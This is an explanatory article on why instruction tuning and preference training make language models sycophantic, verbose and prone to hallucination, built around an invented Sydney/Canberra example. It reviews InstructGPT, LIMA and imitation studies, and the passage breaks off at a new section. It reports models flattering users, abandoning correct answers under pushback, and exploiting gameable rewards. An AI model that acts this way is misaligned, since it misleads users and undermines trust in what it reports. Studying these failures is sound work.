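# Why instruction tuning alone does not align language models: sycophancy, verbosity and hallucination as products of the training signal

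## How a language model becomes an assistant, and the three faults

A large language model is a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing one token after another. A chat assistant is a language model that has been trained further, usually in several stages. The training signal is whatever a stage of training scores the model on, which may be web text, example answers, ratings or answer keys. None of these directly measures what people want from an assistant, and many researchers blame that gap for three familiar faults. Assistants side with the user against the facts (sycophancy), write more than a question needs (verbosity) and state falsehoods with confidence (hallucination).

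To illustrate the training signals, suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, and the model can give only three answers. The short correction says only that the capital is Canberra. The padded correction also names Canberra, but within four paragraphs on Sydney's harbor, its rivalry with Melbourne and the history of the parliament. The agreeing answer confirms that Sydney is the capital. The probabilities and rewards below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the real formulas.

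### Pretraining

Developers first train the model to predict text. At each token of a document, the training run charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the document, $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. The loss on a token is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 2.3 if the probability was 0.1, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training produces a base model by changing $\theta$ in small steps so that the average loss falls.

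Pretraining uses most of the computing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that a model with 32 billion parameters took about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions, and about 9 days for everything afterwards.

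A model minimizes this loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose ten web pages contain the Sydney question, and five continue with the short correction, one with the padded correction and four with agreement. If each answer is treated as a unit, the lowest possible loss comes from giving them probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

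Current base models are also trained on more than raw web text. Many developers add a midtraining phase, which uses the same loss on more carefully chosen documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in theirs, and *K2-Horizon* describes using instruction-following data and records of agents at work at this stage. A base model may therefore have been trained on many assistant-style answers before it is tuned as an assistant, which makes it harder to tell when a fault began.

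### Instruction tuning

Developers next collect instructions, pair each with an example answer and continue training on the pairs. This is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss keeps its form but usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is now the whole prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the example answer. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, leave out user messages, system messages and the output of tools, so that 27.0 billion of their 44.5 billion tokens contribute to the loss.

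The examples used to come from people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and their dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues used nine million examples from public datasets, several of which contain answers that other language models wrote.

Suppose that among ten example answers to questions like the Sydney one, six are short corrections, three are padded, and one agrees because its writer also believed that Sydney was the capital. The loss is now lowest when the model gives these three kinds of answer probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The formula treats every example as the right answer, so training on the mistaken one raises its probability just as training on a correct one does. The formula also never compares two answers to determine which is better.

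Some authors use "instruction tuning" to mean all training after pretraining, and developers often label models that have gone through all of it "Instruct". Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, had supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then training on checked answers. From here on, "instruction tuning" means only training on instructions paired with example answers, as in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

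### Preference training

Choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. In preference training, raters (people, or models standing in for them) see several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. To turn the choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

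The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for each answer, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. For each pair they minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model is trained on data that contains a fair amount of disagreement.

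Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model for high reward. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

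The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to answers that were rare under the old one. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers roughly like those it was trained on. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy would give only the single highest-scoring answer.

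The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by $e$ raised to the power of its reward over $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the old policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

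Now suppose the panel of raters for the Sydney question is poor, with many of them unsure of the fact and rather fond of long answers. Their choices lead to a reward of 1 for the short correction, 1.5 for the padded one and 2 for agreement. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer agreement to the short correction in 73% of comparisons, and the padded correction to the short one in 62%. The instruction-tuned policy gave the three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, in the same order. With $\beta = 1$, these are multiplied by 2.7, 4.5 and 7.4, then rescaled to 44%, 36% and 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the padded correction becomes the most likely answer, at 38%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability of agreement rises to 66%, up from 10% in the instruction-tuned model.

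Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes towards high reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means more pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, so a larger $\beta$ in that paper means more pressure. Developers can also apply pressure without any training, by drawing $N$ answers from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-$N$.

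Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed form for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $s(y)$ for the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of answer $y$ under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the starting policy. For each pair the loss is then

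$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training on the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. Because DPO learns from the same comparisons, it also learns the raters' mistakes.

### Verifiable-reward training

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They set the reward at 10 and used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known solutions and half instructions with constraints a program can test. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through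 a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states that RLHF and RLVR share an objective and differ only in where the reward $r$ comes from.

In the Sydney case, the correct answer is Canberra. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training starts from the policy that preference training produced at $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.25$ for the new stage, both corrections become about 55 times as likely relative to the agreeing answer, which falls from 34% to 1%. The new stage does not reduce padding. The padded correction remains 1.36 times as likely as the short one because the reward does not depend on length.

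| Policy (invented numbers) | Short correction | Padded correction | Agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After instruction tuning | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After preference training, $\beta = 1$ | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| After preference training, $\beta = 0.5$ | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| After preference training, $\beta = 0.25$ | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| After verifiable-reward training, from the $\beta = 0.5$ policy | 42% | 57% | 1% |

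Actual training differs from the table. The algorithms in use only approximate the closed form, and some developers drop the penalty. The Olmo 3 team did so in its reinforcement learning, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The order of the stages also varies. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last, after all the stages with checkable rewards, because a preference score on open-ended answers is the easiest reward to game and they wanted to expose the model to it only briefly. The largest *K2-Horizon* model went through reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training.

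### The three faults

Sycophancy means putting agreement with the user's stated or implied view ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. Researchers have measured several forms of it, and a model can show one without the others.

The mildest form of sycophancy is agreement with a user's opinions. A model might praise an argument in an essay when the user says she is proud of the essay, but criticize the same argument when she doesn't. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for this by requesting feedback on the same passages with and without lines such as "I really like the poem". The five assistants they examined changed their feedback to match the user's stated opinion.

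The Sydney case is an example of agreement with false claims. In the same experiments, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Capitulation happens a turn later, when the model drops a correct answer because the user objects without giving new evidence. For example, a user asks for seven times eight, gets 56 and replies that this looks wrong, and the model apologizes and offers 54. When Sharma and colleagues challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an assistant from that year, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

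A model can be socially sycophantic without making a factual error. For example, a user says he skipped a friend's wedding for a football match and asks how to get the friend to stop sulking. The model offers sympathy and tips without asking whether the friend is right to be upset. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines this behavior as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain around others. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, the models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of their responses, compared with 22% for human respondents, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%.

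It is disputed whether all of that counts as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the test counts warmth as sycophancy, and reports that deliberately cold replies passed it although most of them failed a separate check for appropriate validation. The objection is strongest against the measures of validation and indirect language, which Cheng and colleagues themselves describe as measures of wording. It is weaker against the measures of accepting a doubtful premise or excusing bad conduct, which concern the substance of the advice. The choice of test can even reverse a ranking, so a single figure for "sycophancy" means little unless the reader knows which form it measures. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on the test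 by Cheng and colleagues.

Verbosity is text beyond what a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs. For example, a user asks which time zone Lisbon is in, and the model explains what time zones are before answering in the third paragraph. Verbosity is harder to measure than length, because a long text such as a proof or a contract may need every line. Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among the mistakes their tuned models still made.

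A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. For example, a user asks where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, and the model confidently names a village when the botanist was born elsewhere. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) also studies claims that contradict real-world facts. In work on summarization, the word often means information that is absent from the source text. Ouyang and colleagues used this definition, which counts even a true detail as a hallucination if the source lacks it.

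The agreeing answer about Sydney is both false and sycophantic. To find out which fault is responsible, a tester can ask the same question without the user's claim. If the model then answers Canberra, the claim caused the error. If it still answers Sydney, the error comes from a gap or error in the model's knowledge, which Shapira and colleagues class as a failure of competence rather than sycophancy.

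### Three ways a signal can fail

Sometimes the training signal scores the wrong thing. Next-token loss measures resemblance to existing text, and grading against an answer key that contains only the word "Canberra" doesn't measure length. Correcting the web pages' spelling or making the key more accurate would not change that. A deliberate choice can have the same result. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

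In other cases the training signal targets the right thing, but the data is bad. A developer might ask raters for the most accurate answer when the raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A contractor might write an example answer in good faith and get a fact wrong. Even true data can be bad for a particular model. Becker and colleagues study example answers containing facts that the base model never properly learned, so the model practices guessing when it imitates them.

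Both are cases of objective mismatch, in which a model can do better on the training signal without doing better at what people want. Shapira and colleagues distinguish them in a similar way. They blame the specification of the checker when a program checks the answers and the reward still favors agreement. When the reward comes from comparisons, they attribute this bias to the raters' own preferences.

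The third possibility is that the signal is sound but the model has not fully learned from it. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target policy from reaching it, and a training run can fail to reach a good target. In the last row of the table, the target for the agreeing answer is 1%, but a run that stops early might leave it at 15%. Training on capitals might also fail to carry over to questions about rivers. The closed form also implies that reinforcement learning cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, whatever its reward. As *What Broke & Why* puts it, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", so in practice it does little for very rare answers either.

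Scoring the answers directly with the reward model often shows whether a fault comes from the signal or from incomplete learning. If the agreeing answer scores higher than the short correction, further training on that reward will make the fault worse. If the correction scores higher but the language model still agrees, the reward is probably not the cause, and more training or a wider range of prompts may help. To tell a wrong target from bad data, well-informed raters can repeat the scoring under the same instructions. If they still prefer the agreeing answer, the instructions set the wrong target.

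## Whether imitating good answers can be enough

Instruction tuning takes relatively little computing to turn a base model into an assistant. For their largest model, Ouyang and colleagues used about 5 petaflop/s-days on instruction tuning and 60 on RLHF. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Instruction tuning also needs no raters or reward model, so if good examples could produce a good assistant, developers could stop there.

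Researchers disagree about whether imitating good answers can be enough to align a language model. Some argue that imitation is the wrong goal, however good the examples are. Others argue that a base model already has the abilities an assistant needs, and that a few well-chosen examples, or even a well-written prompt, can bring them out.

### The case against imitation

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) ask how to build a system that behaves as a human wants. They trace many failures to misspecification, the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented. The gap can lie in the training process, in the data, or in situations that training did not cover, and critics of imitation find problems in all three.

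The training loss treats important and unimportant errors alike. Suppose an example answer contains the words "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, having met in Melbourne until then", and the model assigns the year and the comma after it a probability of 0.5 each. Each adds 0.69 to the loss, and raising either probability to 0.9 lowers the loss by the same 0.59. But a wrong year makes the answer false, while a missing comma hardly matters to the reader. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, objects that the loss does not separate important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones.

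The equal weighting would do no harm if a model could learn its examples perfectly, because it would then get years right as often as the writers did. Real models don't, and the tokens that carry wording usually far outnumber those that carry facts, so a model can lower its loss a good deal by learning to phrase things like the examples. Ouyang and colleagues saw a related mismatch between loss and human ratings during instruction tuning. After one pass through the examples, the model began to overfit, as measured by its loss on examples held back from training. They still made 16 passes, because human raters liked the results better.

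The loss also contains no penalty for particular bad answers. Raising the probability of one answer lowers the total for all the others, but the loss does not depend on how that total is divided among them. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "I'm not sure" or to "Sydney". Training on a preference pair that marks "Sydney" as the worse answer lowers the probability of that answer in particular.

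In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how much such comparisons add. Using pairs of better and worse texts, they trained one copy of each model to imitate the better text and another to score it above the worse one. The largest models had 52 billion parameters. They then tested how well each copy picked the better text from new pairs or sets, taking the text to which the copy trained to imitate assigned the highest probability per token as its choice. The copies trained on comparisons did much better on tasks with degrees of quality, such as judging summaries, and their lead tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether code passes its tests.

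Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive, because to teach a matter of degree by imitation, a developer must either keep only the very best examples, which leaves few of them, or train on many that are worse. If the pattern carries over to assistants, imitation should work better for teaching a model to name Australia's capital than for teaching it how long an answer should be or how frankly to criticize a poem. But the experiment tested whether models recognize better text, and the result may not hold for writing it.

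The writers of the training data vary in quality, and the loss rewards copying the poor answers too, as *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator can do no better than its source, except in speed and consistency.

A model can be more consistently right than the writers it imitates. In the Sydney example, six of ten writers gave the short correction, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would get the question right every time. This works only if the writers' mistakes are scattered. If six of the ten had padded their answers, the most probable answer would be a padded one. Feedback can more directly make a model better than its examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters preferred the summaries of models trained on feedback to the human-written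 ones. Some of the advantage came from length, which explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and imitation-trained models with 6.7 billion parameters.

Finally, instruction tuning never trains a model on its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the example's earlier tokens, but in use it has written those earlier tokens itself. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance at each token of writing something that none of the example writers would have written. About 63% of its 200-token answers will then contain at least one such slip, and no example has shown the model how to continue after one. After writing "The capital is Sydney", it may well go on to explain why Sydney was chosen. Preference training does score the model's own writing. Most of the answers that Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare came from their instruction-tuned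 models.

Users also ask questions that the example writers did not foresee. Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" and it answered as if the question made sense. Putting examples of how to handle nonsense into the prompt fixed that case and some others, but GPT-3 still gave nonsense answers to many nonsense questions.

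### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang and colleagues compared the two methods directly. They tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) on example answers, then trained the tuned models further with RLHF to produce InstructGPT. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The team hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot harmful content. For most comparisons, the team could afford only one rater.

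Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Because InstructGPT had both instruction tuning and RLHF while GPT-3 had neither, these comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing InstructGPT with the largest model that had only instruction tuning is a better test of imitation, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way.

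On hallucination, RLHF did worse than instruction tuning alone. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022, gives figures for each version, averaged over the three sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | InstructGPT (with RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with information absent from the source text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
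| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The first row counts hallucinations in the summarization sense. Instruction tuning cut the hallucination rate by four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled it. The paper reports 21% for InstructGPT, which makes the increase even larger. Length may explain part of the difference, since a shorter summary has less room for invented details. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction-tuned model was writing very short or broken text.

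TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, gives the opposite result. Instruction tuning didn't improve the score, while RLHF doubled it. TruthfulQA is closer to measuring hallucination in the sense of false claims about the world, but it covers only a narrow kind of falsehood. The figures therefore don't support a general claim that RLHF makes models either more or less truthful than imitation does.

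The ratings may also have caused InstructGPT's long, hedging answers to simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories. According to the team, this probably happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

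### Copying the manner of a better model

Another company's assistant is a cheaper source of example answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's own and rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better.

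The models scored lower on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with an answer key, after they were trained to imitate ChatGPT. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT itself scored 31. The team suggest that training on chat may have shifted the models' answers away from the format of the tests, so the drop need not mean that they lost knowledge. Even so, it shows that the crowd workers' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

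The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The figure for a second answer from ChatGPT itself was 83%. With training, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the correlation between the length of the model's answers and the length of ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was entirely wrong.

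This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about the loss, since tone and layout recur in every example, whereas a given fact may appear once or never. Narrower imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained instead on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the larger model's score rose from 20 to 27. They still concluded that the way to improve open models was to build better base models. They also warned against training on examples that go beyond a model's own knowledge, the problem that Becker and colleagues later studied.

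### The case for a few good examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, is the best-known evidence for the opposite view. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples, with no preference training.

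"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 were written by the researchers in a uniform tone, and 50 were adapted from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

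LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so that result could reflect either the training method or the quality of the base. The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because Zhou and colleagues tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. In experiments with a smaller LLaMA, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised ChatGPT's average grade of the answers by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

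LIMA also handled most requests that its training examples did not cover. The team graded 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in the training set and found 45% excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures, compared with 50%, 38% and 12% for an ordinary sample of 50 prompts. With only 13 training examples of how to treat harmful requests, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. These samples are small, but they are evidence against the idea that imitation fails as soon as a user asks for something new.

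LIMA also has a simple remedy for the problem of mixed writers: choose better ones. It took top-ranked Stack Exchange answers that other users had given a score of at least 10. Those votes are human preferences, so LIMA used preference data to select its examples even though it never trained on comparisons. It also discarded Stack Exchange answers of fewer than 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, so none of the 400 Stack Exchange examples could teach the model to answer a simple question in one line.

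Like Ouyang and colleagues, the LIMA team found that the loss on held-out text did not track the quality of the answers, so they picked the final checkpoint by hand, between the fifth and tenth pass through the data. Their main results are crowd workers' preferences, the same kind of evidence that led Gudibande and colleagues to overrate their imitation models at first. LIMA shows that 1,000 examples can produce an assistant whose answers people often like. It is much weaker evidence about whether those answers are accurate or concise, or whether the assistant will contradict the user.

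Other researchers have used prompts instead of training. Askell and colleagues put 14 invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, before each user's question. Two of the researchers had written them without much planning. The prompt made the models better at choosing helpful, honest and harmless responses, and larger models benefited more. None of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues aligned base models in 2023 by prompting alone, with a method called Urial. They also compared token probabilities before and after tuning. According to the summary of that work in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens and left the model's representation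 of meaning largely the same.

Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting alone could fully align a model. They wanted a model to be honest about what it can do, and a prompt may only lead it to imitate somebody who sounds honest. Such a model might offer to book a flight because a helpful person would, even though it can't book one.

### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The early evidence shows that superficial methods help, but not how much of alignment they account for. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* set out to measure that share. Superficial changes were enough for safety but fell short in mathematics and on TruthfulQA. If that holds more widely, a developer could teach a model to refuse dangerous requests through superficial changes alone, but would need deeper changes to get it to avoid common misconceptions.

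Part of the dispute is about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that supporters have used three different kinds of evidence: tuning on few examples, changing few parameters, and changing only the prompt. Critics have exploited the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that adapts a base model to a task, and counts the hypothesis as true of that task if a short program is enough. LIMA's training set is about three megabytes of text, compared with 130 gigabytes for the model's 65 billion parameters at two bytes each.

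Even a short program, such as the five-word instruction "Always agree with the user", can make a large difference to users. A base model has learned from both patient experts and flatterers, and it can write like either. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, both abilities come from pretraining, but this leaves open which one a given set of examples will bring out. One can therefore accept the hypothesis and still think imitation is a poor training goal, much as Gudibande and colleagues did when they described fine-tuning as a lightweight way to extract what a model already knows.

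Later work has also narrowed the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. The models' internal representations of text fit the hypothesis, but in some models, including Gemma 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, less of the information was available at the point where the model gives its answer. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents text but not for the model as a whole. This matters for all three faults because a user sees only the answer. An assistant that represents Canberra as Australia's capital but answers Sydney still misleads the user.

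*Represented but misread* also cites evidence that the gains from fine-tuning keep growing as the data grows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 1,000 examples are enough. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* objects to the word "superficial" because it dismisses post-training as cosmetic when the field has come so far. The objection is fair for reasoning and agent work, which goes well beyond the chat prompts behind LIMA's well-known results. For ordinary questions, the evidence that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge still looks good.

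### Example answers written by other models

Many public instruction datasets contain answers from models that had already been through preference training. A model trained on them can learn the results of that training without seeing any comparisons between answers. If a developer reports that instruction tuning alone produced an accurate and polite assistant, we therefore need to know who wrote the examples before crediting imitation.

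The loss formula shows why. Suppose a developer draws answers from a teacher model $\pi_T$ and trains a student $\pi_\theta$ on them. The student's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term, the entropy of the teacher's answers, does not depend on the student. The second is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. So if preference training has shifted the teacher's probabilities, the ideal student reproduces that shift without being trained on the reward.

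In the Sydney example, a student trained to imitate the model that was trained on preferences at $\beta = 0.25$ would learn to agree with the user 66% of the time. Its developer, having used only instruction tuning, might blame imitation for a fault that came from the teacher's raters. A student of the model that went through verifiable-reward training would agree only 1% of the time, and people would credit imitation for an improvement that came from the answer key. That student would also learn the teacher's 57% rate of padding. Developers can also use imitation deliberately, for instance by writing synthetic examples in which the assistant politely contradicts a mistaken user.

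As Gudibande and colleagues trained their models on more of ChatGPT's answers, the models produced less toxic text and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave that way, and the models learned the behavior from its answers alone. Gudibande and colleagues note that models that imitate another also take on its weaknesses and biases.

Filtering has a similar effect even when people write every answer. If an editor keeps a fraction $a(y)$ of the answers of each kind, the proportions in the dataset become

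$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, a(y')}$$

If an editor keeps each answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the distribution of the remaining answers is the solution of the RLHF objective for a reward of $\beta \log a(y)$, with the original distribution as the reference. Suppose the ten example answers about Sydney become a much larger set with the same proportions, 60% short corrections, 30% padded ones and 10% agreeing answers. An editor who keeps 90% of the short corrections, half of the padded ones and a tenth of the agreeing answers leaves a dataset with 77%, 21% and 1%. A model trained on this dataset still learns by imitation, but the editor's preferences now decide much of what it learns. LIMA's use of Stack Exchange votes is a mild case of this.

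The older experiments are in some ways cleaner tests of imitation. Ouyang and colleagues had people write their examples, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided model-generated answers, whereas Alpaca relied on them. The instruction data in midtraining makes experiments on current base models harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that text written by language models would also end up in data collected from the web. On a base model from 2026, the results of even an experiment with a handful of human-written examples, or with a prompt alone, may therefore reflect the preference training of earlier assistants.

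## The view that fine-tuning teaches models to state what they do not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, that even error-free example answers might teach a model to hallucinate. The writer of an example answer can't see which facts the model learned in pretraining. If the answer contains a fact the model lacks, training pushes the model to state something it doesn't know. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already attributed the poor calibration of models trained by imitation to demonstrators who may know more than the model. Goldberg (2023) wrote up and extended Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

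### The argument worked on one question

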